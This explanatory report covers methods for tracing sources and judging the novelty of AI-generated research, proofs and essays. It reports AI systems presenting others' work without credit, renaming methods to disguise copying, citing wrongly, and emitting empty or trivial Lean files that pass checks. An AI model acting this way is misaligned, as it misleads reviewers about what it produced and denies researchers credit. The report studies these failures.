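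*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes TrackStar, which applies gradient methods to a whole pretraining corpus. The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 365 million short passages and documents, totaling 160 billion tokens. They stored a shortened gradient for every passage, approximated the Hessian in a single pass over the data, and scored every passage against each query. They didn't have to narrow the corpus first by matching words, as some earlier work did. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and the corpus.

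If each shortened gradient were 4,000 two-byte numbers, an index of this corpus would take about 3 terabytes. That is feasible for a developer, but checking the results is much harder. The most direct check, the one in the toy example, would take 365 million training runs for this corpus. It is more practical to retrain on a few hundred random subsets, add up the scores of the documents in each subset, and see whether the loss on the output falls as the total rises. Researchers can do this with small models, but even a few hundred runs would be extremely expensive for a model with 8 billion parameters. Success with a small model is weak evidence that the scores are right for a large one.

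A check that takes less computation is to train the finished model a little more on the top-ranked documents and see whether the output becomes more likely. If it does, the documents can push the model towards the output, but the model might have produced it without them.

### Why the top-ranked document may not be the source

In the toy example, the model outputs 4, which is also in its training data, but the number 5 has the most influence on that output. This is because the model's parameter is 3, and 5 pulls it upwards more strongly than 4 does. Similarly, for the genealogy website's stock sentence, a page about another family could rank above the one with the right surname in influence.

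A memorised document can receive a low influence score because the model has learned it so well. If the model gives each token of a passage a probability close to 1, the loss on the passage and its gradient are both close to zero, and the influence formula multiplies by that gradient. Some methods rescale all gradients to the same length to reduce this problem, but the direction of a very small gradient may be mostly noise.

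An attribution method also scores every training document and has no separate result for "no source". Even if the student's essay were entirely original, the method would rank some document first, perhaps a history textbook.

The teacher could ignore scores below some threshold. To choose the threshold, she would need outputs she already knew were original, along with known examples of every way a model might copy. Even then, if the highest score were low, the essay's main idea could have come from 10,000 documents that each contributed a little.

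Duplicates hide a document's influence. If 100 websites carry the same article, removing one copy hardly changes the model, so a method that measures influence accurately gives each copy a low score. Retraining can mislead for the same reason, as in the deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues. Someone who retrained a model without one website's copy could get the same sentence again and wrongly conclude that the article didn't influence it.

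## Checking whether a research idea or invention is new

A patent examiner tests an invention for novelty, not originality. If the invention was public before the inventor applied, the application fails. "Prior art" is the patent lawyers' term for the earlier patents, articles and products that can defeat an application.

Every patent application contains claims, which are numbered sentences listing the invention's features. Suppose a claim describes a pencil with an eraser, a pocket clip and a small lamp. If an old catalogue shows a pencil with all three, the claim isn't new. If the catalogue shows only the eraser and the clip, and a magazine describes the lamp, the claim passes the novelty test because no single source contains all three features. The examiner may still reject it under a separate test for obvious combinations.

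The applicant doesn't have to prove that nobody ever made such a pencil. Instead, the examiner has to find one in the limited hours the patent office allows for each application. If the examiner finds none and the application meets the other requirements, the office grants the patent.

A court can still invalidate a patent after it is granted. A company sued over the pencil can pay people to spend months reading foreign theses and old trade magazines, and one document that shows all three features is enough to defeat the claim. In a US court, the company has to prove the claim invalid by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Challengers search hardest for prior art against patents that cost them money, so the share of disputed patents that courts strike down doesn't show how often examiners miss prior art.

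Some prior art is impossible to find at first. Patent offices normally keep an application secret for 18 months, but it can still count against someone who files later.

### What experts find when they look for a source

Reviewers, rather than a patent office, usually judge whether a research idea is new, and they rely on what they already know about the field. Their judgment can be wrong when the idea comes from a language model. In 2024, Si and colleagues gave experts a shuffled set of research proposals by people and by a language model, and the experts rated the model's proposals as more novel.

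The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the proposals had already passed an automatic novelty check. According to *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, the system generated about 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, expanded the roughly 200 remaining ideas and ranked them in a tournament. It then searched the database Semantic Scholar for similar papers and had the model compare each proposal with the ten closest. This novelty check removed only about 1 per cent of the proposals.

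Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that such documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, all of them by language models:

- 36 new proposals, which Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' software
- four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples
- ten papers that the developers of The AI Scientist, a system that automates research, had published as examples

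The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5, and only two a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the suspected sources. These researchers confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent of the 50 documents, and Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the researchers in the other six.

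Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples, which the developers had chosen to show what their systems could do. One was a proposal for measuring how certain a language model is of its answers. It followed a 2023 paper step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

Asking the experts to look for sources probably changed how they read. A reviewer asked for a novelty score compares the proposal with papers she remembers, and an unfamiliar term can make an old method seem new. An expert who has to find the source works out what the method does and searches for papers that describe the same thing. She can also support her suspicion with a document that others can check.

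The same instruction may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the supposed source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study also included no proposals by people, so it doesn't show whether 24 per cent is unusually high. The same experts didn't rate the documents without the instruction, so part of the difference from the earlier study may have other causes. But the experts had limited time, and Gupta and Pruthi think the true share is probably higher.

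Newer AI systems may copy less, but high novelty ratings can't show that they do. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts rated research plans from five multi-step AI systems. The plans from two of the systems averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. The researchers take the ratings as evidence that such systems are less prone to plagiarism, but nobody searched for sources the plans might have copied.

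### Finding the source and recognising it

To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o turn 480 published papers into disguised research proposals. They then asked two models to detect the copying under three conditions:

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
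| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o leads in the last row, probably because it wrote the disguised copies. Both models recognised most copies when they were given the source, but did much worse when they had to find it. If each model recognises a source equally well whether it is given the source or finds it, Claude's searches found about 58 per cent of the sources and GPT-4o's about 77 per cent.

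Neither Turnitin nor OpenScholar, which searches 45 million academic papers by meaning, detected any of the 36 disguised proposals. For the documents in the expert study whose sources were confirmed, OpenScholar listed the right paper once and Turnitin never did. All the proposals in these tests were copies, so the results don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an original idea.

### An audit of novelty checks

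In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They tested seven existing checks, most from systems that automate research, and a new one of their own, CLAIMNOV. Each check received only a short proposal and the titles and abstracts of a pool of earlier papers.

For the copied ideas, the researchers took papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise each one as a new proposal at four levels:

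1. The proposal says "we will" where the paper says "we did", and keeps the technical content.
2. It paraphrases the whole text.
3. It gives a different motivation, reorders the contributions and leaves the method unnamed.
4. It starts from a different theory or problem and replaces exact numbers with general statements, so that a hurried reader would think it unrelated to the paper.

At levels 3 and 4, a model confirmed that the main contribution was unchanged. The 95 papers yielded 380 disguised proposals. The papers appeared after the judging model's training ended, so it couldn't recognise them from memory. Each check ran on every proposal twice, once with the source in the pool and once without it. Without the source, the check should have let the proposal through.

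For the new ideas, a model generated 3,000 proposals that built on 30 papers from 2025. Another model kept those with at least one contribution that appeared in a paper after March 2026 and none that appeared in the pool of older papers. The researchers drew 400 of these "later-realised" ideas, which a good check should also accept as new.

| Check | Copies caught, of 380 | Rejected without the source, of 380 | Later-realised ideas rejected |
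|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' check | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| CLAIMNOV | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' check caught every copy, but it also rejected nearly everything else. In the original system it had removed only about 1 per cent of proposals, though that system used a different judging model and compared proposals with different papers. A check's strictness in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its strictness in another.

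The table is somewhat unfair to ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and version 2 of the AI Scientist, because they don't normally give a pass or fail and Liu and colleagues had to add a decision rule. With the best possible threshold, ScholarEval would have caught 359 copies and rejected 29.5 per cent of the ideas that were later realised.

### How CLAIMNOV works

CLAIMNOV breaks a proposal into its main claims, usually two or three. It labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result, and uses embeddings to find the closest claims of the same type in the pool, at least ten if there are enough. A language model then rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely). CLAIMNOV converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, starting with the best match and halving the weight each time:

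```
coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + ...) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...)
```

The novelty of the claim is 1 minus its coverage. If one earlier paper covers the claim completely and the nine other matches are unrelated, the coverage is about 0.5, so the claim counts as half new even though it isn't new at all. Liu and colleagues found no good threshold for such scores. CLAIMNOV instead gets its verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reads the matched claims and decides whether any one paper already solves the same main problem in the same way.

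Without the list of matched claims, the same model read only the eight closest abstracts and rejected 11.8 per cent of the later-realised ideas instead of 1.5 per cent. A stricter rule, which rejected a proposal if any paper had already established its central claim, caught all 380 copies but also rejected 56.8 per cent of the later-realised ideas.

Most research combines new contributions with known ones, and people often disagree about which are which. In another part of the study, two annotators read 100 peer reviews that a language model had flagged as saying a contribution already existed. They disagreed in 19 cases about whether the reviewer was disputing the contribution's novelty.

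### What the 97 per cent leaves out

CLAIMNOV's success rate of 97 per cent on disguised papers measures recognition, not search. The researchers had put the source in a pool of at most 20 papers, so CLAIMNOV never had to find it in the scientific literature. In a smaller test with 40 sources, they enlarged the pools to about 200 papers:

| Level of disguise | Caught with about 20 papers | Caught with about 200 papers |
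|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 2 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| 3 | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| 4 | 35 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

A real search covers millions of papers. Gupta and Pruthi's test gives a rough estimate that searches find between 58 and 77 per cent of sources. If CLAIMNOV relied on such searches and recognised 97 per cent of the sources they found, it would catch about 56 to 74 per cent of copies. This is only an illustration, because the two tests used different disguises.

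The false-alarm figure of 1.5 per cent is also uncertain, because not all the later-realised ideas were new. When human annotators compared 45 of them with the 20 most similar earlier papers, they judged 17 to have been done already. The researchers had deliberately included doubtful cases in this sample, and after correcting for that, they estimate that about 60 per cent of the 400 ideas were new. Only one person judged each idea, and experts often disagree about whether an idea is new.

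CLAIMNOV rejected none of the 17 ideas that the annotators considered old and two of the 28 that they considered new. The annotators also checked 15 ideas from a second group, which a model had matched to earlier papers, and agreed that nine were already done. A version of CLAIMNOV rejected only one of those nine. The simpler judge that read only abstracts rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that the annotators thought were new. CLAIMNOV may therefore be good at recognising a deliberately disguised paper but poor at recognising an idea that a model has repeated without being told to.

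### The enzyme that two groups found

Liu and colleagues mention several AI results that look like real discoveries. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced one of them, a group of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 Claude agents took 21 hours to search more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Next to the gene for one of these enzymes, an agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats resembling CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent then searched the scientific literature. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme,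 so Anthropic's claim of novelty concerned the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He called it "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

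Mestre had not published his results, but he had shared them with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that he and his colleagues had used Claude regularly for three years. He had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. The reporters reviewed messages, figures and other material that seemed to show Claude had been extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had known about the work for years.

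Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

The first part of the reply is about novelty in the public record, and Mestre's unpublished drafts don't contradict it. A 2023 patent application that lists him as a co-inventor covers the enzymes but probably doesn't describe the repeats, because Mestre dates their discovery to a little over a year before Anthropic's announcement. A literature search could therefore have found no earlier report of the repeats even if the Copenhagen group discovered them first.

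The rest of the reply is about whether Claude's result derived from Mestre's work. If the reply is correct, it rules out the possibility that worried him most, that Anthropic trained a later model on his conversations. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's training data and internal records.

Mestre's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. He doubts that the agents could have found such rare genes so quickly, but if all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they worked almost 20,000 hours in total. He also notes that both groups used the same data from a 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA that these viruses produce in an infected microbe. But anyone who found the repeats and wanted to know whether they produce RNA would have reason to look for such data, so the overlap is weaker evidence of copying than a shared mistake would be.

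Mestre told the reporters that coincidences happen and that many people in his field do similar work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, published in October, found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his unpublished research. Mestre said he couldn't be sure whether it had, and that nobody could settle the question without looking more closely at what the agents had done.

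## Checking whether a mathematical proof is new

In the enzyme dispute, outsiders could not check whether Claude's finding was right or whether it was new. In mathematics, a program can often determine whether a result is right, leaving only the question of whether it is new.

Suppose the student hands in a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, written for Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Her file could look like this:

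```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := Even.add hm hn
```

The part before `:=` states the theorem that if natural numbers m and n are both even, then m + n is even. The part after it is the student's proof, which only applies `Even.add`, a theorem someone else had already proved in Lean's library, Mathlib. Lean accepts the file because the proof is correct, even though Euclid proved the theorem more than 2,000 years ago.

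Lean can show that a theorem is true but not that it is new, because novelty, like originality, depends on every possible earlier source. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, therefore treats a Lean-checked proof as only part of the evidence for a research claim. That evidence also includes a search for earlier work and proper attribution.

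### What Lean settles

A simple check can accept a Lean file that doesn't prove the intended theorem, whether by mistake or on purpose. The file might contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivially true. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a stricter checker called Comparator. It accepts a file only if the file proves exactly the statement on a trusted list, uses no extra assumptions, and passes a fresh check by Lean's core program.

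A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In one part of a problem about the density of sets of numbers, an AI agent disproved the conjecture under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

### Erdős Problem 728

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on the Erdős Problems website. Problem 728 involves factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, if a = 4, b = 3 and n = 6, then 144 divides 720 and the gap is 1.

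On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Harmonic's Aristotle system had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem was vaguely worded, and users of the website's forum decided that the proof settled only one version. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version the users had agreed on, and Aristotle produced a second proof on 6 January. This proof shows that the gap can be as large as any fixed multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

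A forum user called KoishiChan then looked for an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that KoishiChan had been very successful at finding published solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved. This time KoishiChan found none. That is better evidence of originality than a failed search by someone without that record, but Sothanaphan adds that an earlier solution may still exist and that nobody can disprove this. The problem's status is therefore "solved by AI, with no earlier solution found".

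The method is less new than the theorem. The proof reduces the problem to whether one binomial coefficient divides another, then uses Kummer's theorem, by which the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For m = 3 and p = 2, the binary sum 11 + 11 = 110 has two carries, and "6 choose 3" is 20 = 2² × 5. The proof then counts the numbers m that give too few carries and shows that enough others remain.

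In 2015, Carl Pomerance used Kummer's theorem to prove related results, also by treating the digits of m as if they were random. His theorem covered a fixed gap, while the new one lets the gap grow with n. When forum users asked him about the AI's proof, he replied that a small change to his argument should give a similar result, and he soon wrote up the modified version.

GPT-5.2 Pro may have learned the approach from Pomerance's paper or put it together from standard tools. The Lean file shows which library theorems the proof uses, including Kummer's, but not where the idea of combining them came from.

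### How much expert attention is worth

Many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure. Bloom writes that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. An old journal could contain a solution to such a problem without anyone having linked the two.

He contrasts them with three famous problems that AI has also solved. One is the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved it. Mathematicians had written many papers on each problem, so many of them would have noticed a published solution.

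For a famous problem, the attention of specialists can substitute for a literature search. Suppose an earlier solution exists and each specialist has a 30 per cent chance of knowing about it. If two specialists have looked at the problem, the chance that neither knows is 0.7², or 49 per cent. With 20 specialists, the chance that none of them knows is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because specialists read the same journals and may all miss a paper from another field.

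Expert attention is weaker evidence that the method is new. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small change to existing methods, overlooked by everyone, may solve even a famously difficult problem, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged old one.

Most conjectures get much less attention than these, and even the label "open" can be wrong. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, collected conjectures from recent preprints and had a language model label those that were still open. A second model checked 2,261 of them and rejected 337, or 15 per cent.

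Jenne and colleagues then gave 200 randomly chosen conjectures to three of OpenAI's models. The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, of which 84 per cent passed a review by another copy of the same model. A model also judged how new the counterexamples were. It classed about 60 per cent of those that passed the review in the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning examples a specialist would try first, and the rest as standard constructions. No expert checked whether the results were correct or new, so these figures are rough.

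### First Proof's unpublished problems

A tester can avoid one part of the search by starting with problems whose solutions nobody has published. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, does this. For its second batch, researchers contributed ten problems that had come up in their own work. They had solved each one but kept the solution off the internet, and they had agreed not to discuss it with AI systems that might store the conversation.

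Even the people who contributed problems sometimes missed earlier work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers dropped two candidate problems after trying them on language models. In one case, the answer followed immediately from a published result. In the other, a model found a paper from which the contributor's result could be quickly derived.

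The organisers ran four systems between 28 May and 1 June 2026 and received 39 solutions. Thirty expert referees graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade. On a problem about random heat flow, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

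Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. He wrote a variant for First Proof to which his published theorem did not directly apply. A solver would have to find a new proof or adapt his. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his:

- ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, followed parts of his paper line by line. It used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, and didn't cite him.
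- A system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) disguised his arguments lightly but kept the four labels. It cited two older papers on Möbius bands and left his out.
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him, but only as background for the second half of its solution. It didn't mention that the first half closely followed his paper.

The fourth system, Princeton's Momus, openly relied on Schwartz's theorem. But the theorem didn't apply to the variant, and the referees rejected the solution.

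Schwartz's solution to the variant was unpublished, so the systems couldn't have copied it, but they could still have copied his published proof of the original theorem. Using an unpublished problem therefore guarantees that the exact answer isn't in print, but not that the method is new.

The labels make copying much more likely than coincidence. Anyone who solves the problem may need the same geometry, but they could use letters other than B, T, D and H. The evidence was weaker for Problem 1, where referees noticed that two solutions used a technique from papers by the logician Dan Turetsky without citing him. They thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had been exposed to his work, partly because the problem shared keywords with the title of one of his papers.

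These are the numbers of solutions in which referees found citation problems:

| System | Solutions | Missing citation | Wrong citation | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| UCLA | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Momus | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In all, 23 of the 39 solutions had at least one such problem. Momus's low count isn't necessarily a good sign, because referees have less reason to trace the sources of a proof that fails.

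Citation problems had little effect on the grades. The organisers told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. All three adaptations of Schwartz's proof received that grade, which counts as a pass. If a person had submitted ProofCouncil's solution to a journal, the editors would probably have rejected it immediately.

### Asking for citations

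Telling a system to cite its sources doesn't solve the problem. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers prompted every system they tested to give full citations.

Jenne and colleagues also asked for citations in their first round, and their models gave an average of 3.3 per answer, not counting the paper that contained the conjecture. But the models made a median of 40 search queries per conjecture and seemed to spend effort on the literature instead of the problem. For the later rounds, the researchers turned off web search and told the models not to discuss whether the conjecture was already solved. About 60 per cent of the citations in those rounds were to named theorems. Citing a named theorem credits a well-known result, but not necessarily the paper whose argument the proof follows.

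### The cost of checking

The proofs were easier to produce than to check. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten attempts cost $117 in total, and the UCLA system's cost about $4,800. The 30 referees then met for two days, and Abouzaid called the difficulty of checking the solutions one of the main findings. Later that summer, OpenAI said its solutions to ten long-open problems cost about $2,000, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June, the International Mathematical Union had endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which accuses AI companies of "threatening the integrity of proof and attribution".

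First Proof's problems also work only once as a test of this kind. The organisers published the human solutions on 10 June 2026, so a system that tries the problems now may have read the answers. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their system Ansatz passed all ten. A language model judged nine of the proofs complete, and a partial result counted as the tenth pass. This grading was for correctness, so it doesn't show whether the proof of Schwartz's problem was more original than the earlier ones.

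### Search engines for theorems

Ordinary text search often misses an earlier theorem. "Every group of prime order is cyclic" and "a group with p elements, where p is prime, has a single generator" state the same fact with few words in common.

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes two search engines that look for theorems by meaning. TheoremSearch holds 9.2 million statements from arXiv (the main preprint server for mathematics) and seven other sources. For each statement, it computes an embedding from a short plain-language description. Matlas holds 8.07 million statements from 1,900 textbooks and from 435,000 journal articles published between 1826 and 2025.

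Porto's own system, AViD, uses both engines to judge whether the theorems in a paper are new. A language model first translates each theorem into Lean. AViD then works through these steps:

1. It tries six automatic proof methods for 10 to 30 seconds each. If one succeeds, AViD calls the theorem trivial.
2. It searches Mathlib for the theorem.
3. If Mathlib doesn't have it, AViD searches TheoremSearch and Matlas and discards anything published after the paper. A language model then judges whether each remaining statement is equivalent to the theorem, more general, more specific or different.
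4. If Mathlib does have it, AViD compares the two proofs, because a known theorem can have a new proof.

For the last step, AViD lists the library theorems and definitions that each proof uses, leaving out basic machinery that nearly every proof needs. If P(A) and P(B) are the two lists, the distance between the proofs is

```
distance = 1 − (number of items in both P(A) and P(B)) / (number of items in either)
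```

Two proofs that √2 is irrational used 18 distinct items in total and shared five of them, so the distance between the proofs was 1 − 5/18, or 0.72. AViD counts two proofs as different if their distance is above 0.5.

The distance can miss a difference between ideas. Euclid and Euler proved in very different ways that there are infinitely many primes. When Porto had both proofs translated into Lean, each translation simply used Mathlib's existing theorem, and the distance between them was only 0.5. Porto tried the measure on five pairs of proofs and didn't use it in the test on real papers.

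### Why AViD found none of the earlier work

For that test, Porto collected 26 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because someone else had already proved the result. A closer study compared five of these with five ordinary papers. The model produced Lean statements for seven of the ten, but only four were faithful, all from withdrawn papers. AViD didn't find the earlier work for any of the four.

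The matches AViD first reported were mistakes. It matched a 2012 paper with one from 2018, which was too late to be the source. It also matched three papers with themselves because the search engines had already indexed them. Porto fixed both errors and warns that they can affect any checker that searches an index containing the papers under test.

Porto identifies three obstacles that other systems would also face. The first is translation, because Lean can accept a file that doesn't express the original theorem. In early trials, the model produced empty files, which Lean accepts because they contain no errors. After Porto banned these, the model defined a "congruent number" as `True`, which captures none of the real definition. Later it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem, and in another case stated only half of an "if and only if". Someone has to read each translation,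 or AViD may search for the wrong theorem.

The second obstacle, coverage, matters most. Twelve of the 26 withdrawal notices named the earlier work. Porto searched for all twelve works by name in both TheoremSearch and Matlas and found none of them. A better translation, similarity measure or judge couldn't have helped, because neither one contained the works.

Most of the twelve predate arXiv, which began in 1991. One is a result that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved around 1928. Matlas includes articles from that period, but only from 180 selected journals. The sample is small, and it may make the problem look easier than it is, because these papers were withdrawn only after somebody recognised the duplicates. A theorem that everyone has forgotten would be harder to find.

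The third obstacle is that arXiv removes a paper's source files when the authors withdraw it. Porto checked 25 other papers withdrawn for duplication, and none still had its files. So other researchers can't repeat the test from arXiv, and anyone who wants to build a larger one has to save the files before withdrawal.

Coverage is less of a problem when all the competing results are recent. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used a language model to help find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Others confirmed it in Lean and another proof assistant within hours, and within days people were circulating related counterexamples in higher dimensions. A search engine could index all of these, but AViD reads a preprint's date from its arXiv number, which gives only the year and month,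 so it couldn't tell which of two papers posted in the same week came first.

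## Records of how a work was made

Two mathematicians who post the same theorem in the same week may be able to show who had it first if they kept dated drafts. Dated drafts are a simple kind of provenance record, which is a log or signed statement of how someone made a work and from what materials.

With such a record, a checker may not need to find the source. Suppose the teacher replays the writing of the student's essay and sees all 600 words arrive in a single paste. She then knows the student didn't compose the essay in that document, even if no search finds the text. The student may have written it in another program, so the teacher still has to ask.

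A finished text often gives no hint of how it was written. *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it* reports that similar final essays can come from very different writing processes. In one of its studies, 77 college students wrote essays with access to ChatGPT while researchers recorded their keystrokes and prompts. Some students didn't use AI, some used it only for planning or reviewing, and some had it write the whole essay.

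### What the main records contain

| Record | What it captures | Who vouches for it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly Authorship | Typed, pasted and AI-assisted text | Grammarly | How the text entered the document |
| Turnitin Clarity | Draft history, pastes, typing patterns, writing time | Turnitin | How the text took shape in Turnitin's workspace |
| Version-control history | Saved versions of a program | The programmer | The order of the versions |
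| C2PA content credentials | A file's creation, edits and ingredients | The camera or software that signs them | What that tool recorded |
| in-toto and SLSA attestations | Files that enter and leave each build step | The people or machines that carry out the steps | Which source code produced a program |
| An AI agent's log | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls | The agent's operator | What the agent opened during the session |

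In August 2024, Grammarly announced Authorship, which records how a text is written. The writer can turn the recording on or off and preview the report, and according to Grammarly's *Authorship* page, she decides whether to share it. Tarleton State University's *Grammarly for Education* explains that the report labels text pasted from a desktop program or a private browser window as copied from an unknown source. During the trial period, Grammarly labelled AI text that a student retyped by hand as "typed by a human", which is accurate but doesn't mean that the student composed it.

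The labels can also be wrong. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, the writing teacher Anna Mills reports that the tool marked dictated text as pasted when she tested it. In November 2025, Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* criticised how the reports labelled AI text. Grammarly's owner replied that it was changing how the reports display "humanized" text and working on correct labels for text from Google's Gemini.

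Turnitin launched Clarity in March 2025 as a paid add-on, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Product Offers AI-Powered Writing Tools with Instructor Guardrails* (2025). Students write inside it, and instructors can replay the draft history as a video.

Programmers usually have a similar record in a version-control system such as Git, which stores successive versions called commits. Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old commit alters the hashes of all later ones. But the programmer's own computer supplies the name and date on each commit, and she can rewrite the history before anyone else has a copy. A copy on an independent server is better evidence because it shows that the code existed by the day the server received it. A history that begins with a complete, working function doesn't show where the programmer got that function.

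Other records use digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a file, and that anyone can check. Under C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, a tool attaches a signed list to a file, most often an image or video. The list records the file's hash, the edits made and any earlier files that went into it. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file or the list since the tool signed them. It doesn't show that the list is complete, and anyone can remove the list. It also doesn't show that the work is original, because a camera will sign a photograph of somebody else's painting.

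In-toto and SLSA protect software between its source code and the finished program. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan listing the steps and who may carry them out. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of its input and output files, so a checker can confirm that nobody swapped a file between steps. SLSA grades the evidence about how a program was built. Level 1 requires a record of the build, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the people whose code it builds. All these records start with the source code the student supplied, so they could be perfect even if she copied her classmate's function.

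An AI agent's log also covers its search for material. Blanchard's log of the chardet rewrite showed that Claude had read several old files, which contradicted his first account. In the enzyme dispute, Anthropic would hold any comparable log of the 950 agents' work. Someone who keeps a log of their own agent can leave out an awkward entry. Publishing the log's hash when the session ends makes later changes detectable, but not earlier omissions. A log is more reliable if an independent party runs the only connection between the agent and the outside world and records everything that passes through it.

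### Telling composing from copying by keystrokes

A student who knows that her teacher will see a paste can retype the text instead. Several studies have tried to recognise retyping from the timing and order of keystrokes.

Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, took 500 well-rated essays that online workers had composed in up to 30 minutes, and paid other workers to retype them word for word. The two groups typed very differently:

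| Average per essay | Composed | Retyped |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (counting those over 0.2 seconds) | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Revisions | 126 | 52 |
| Final text as a share of all text typed | 82% | 95% |

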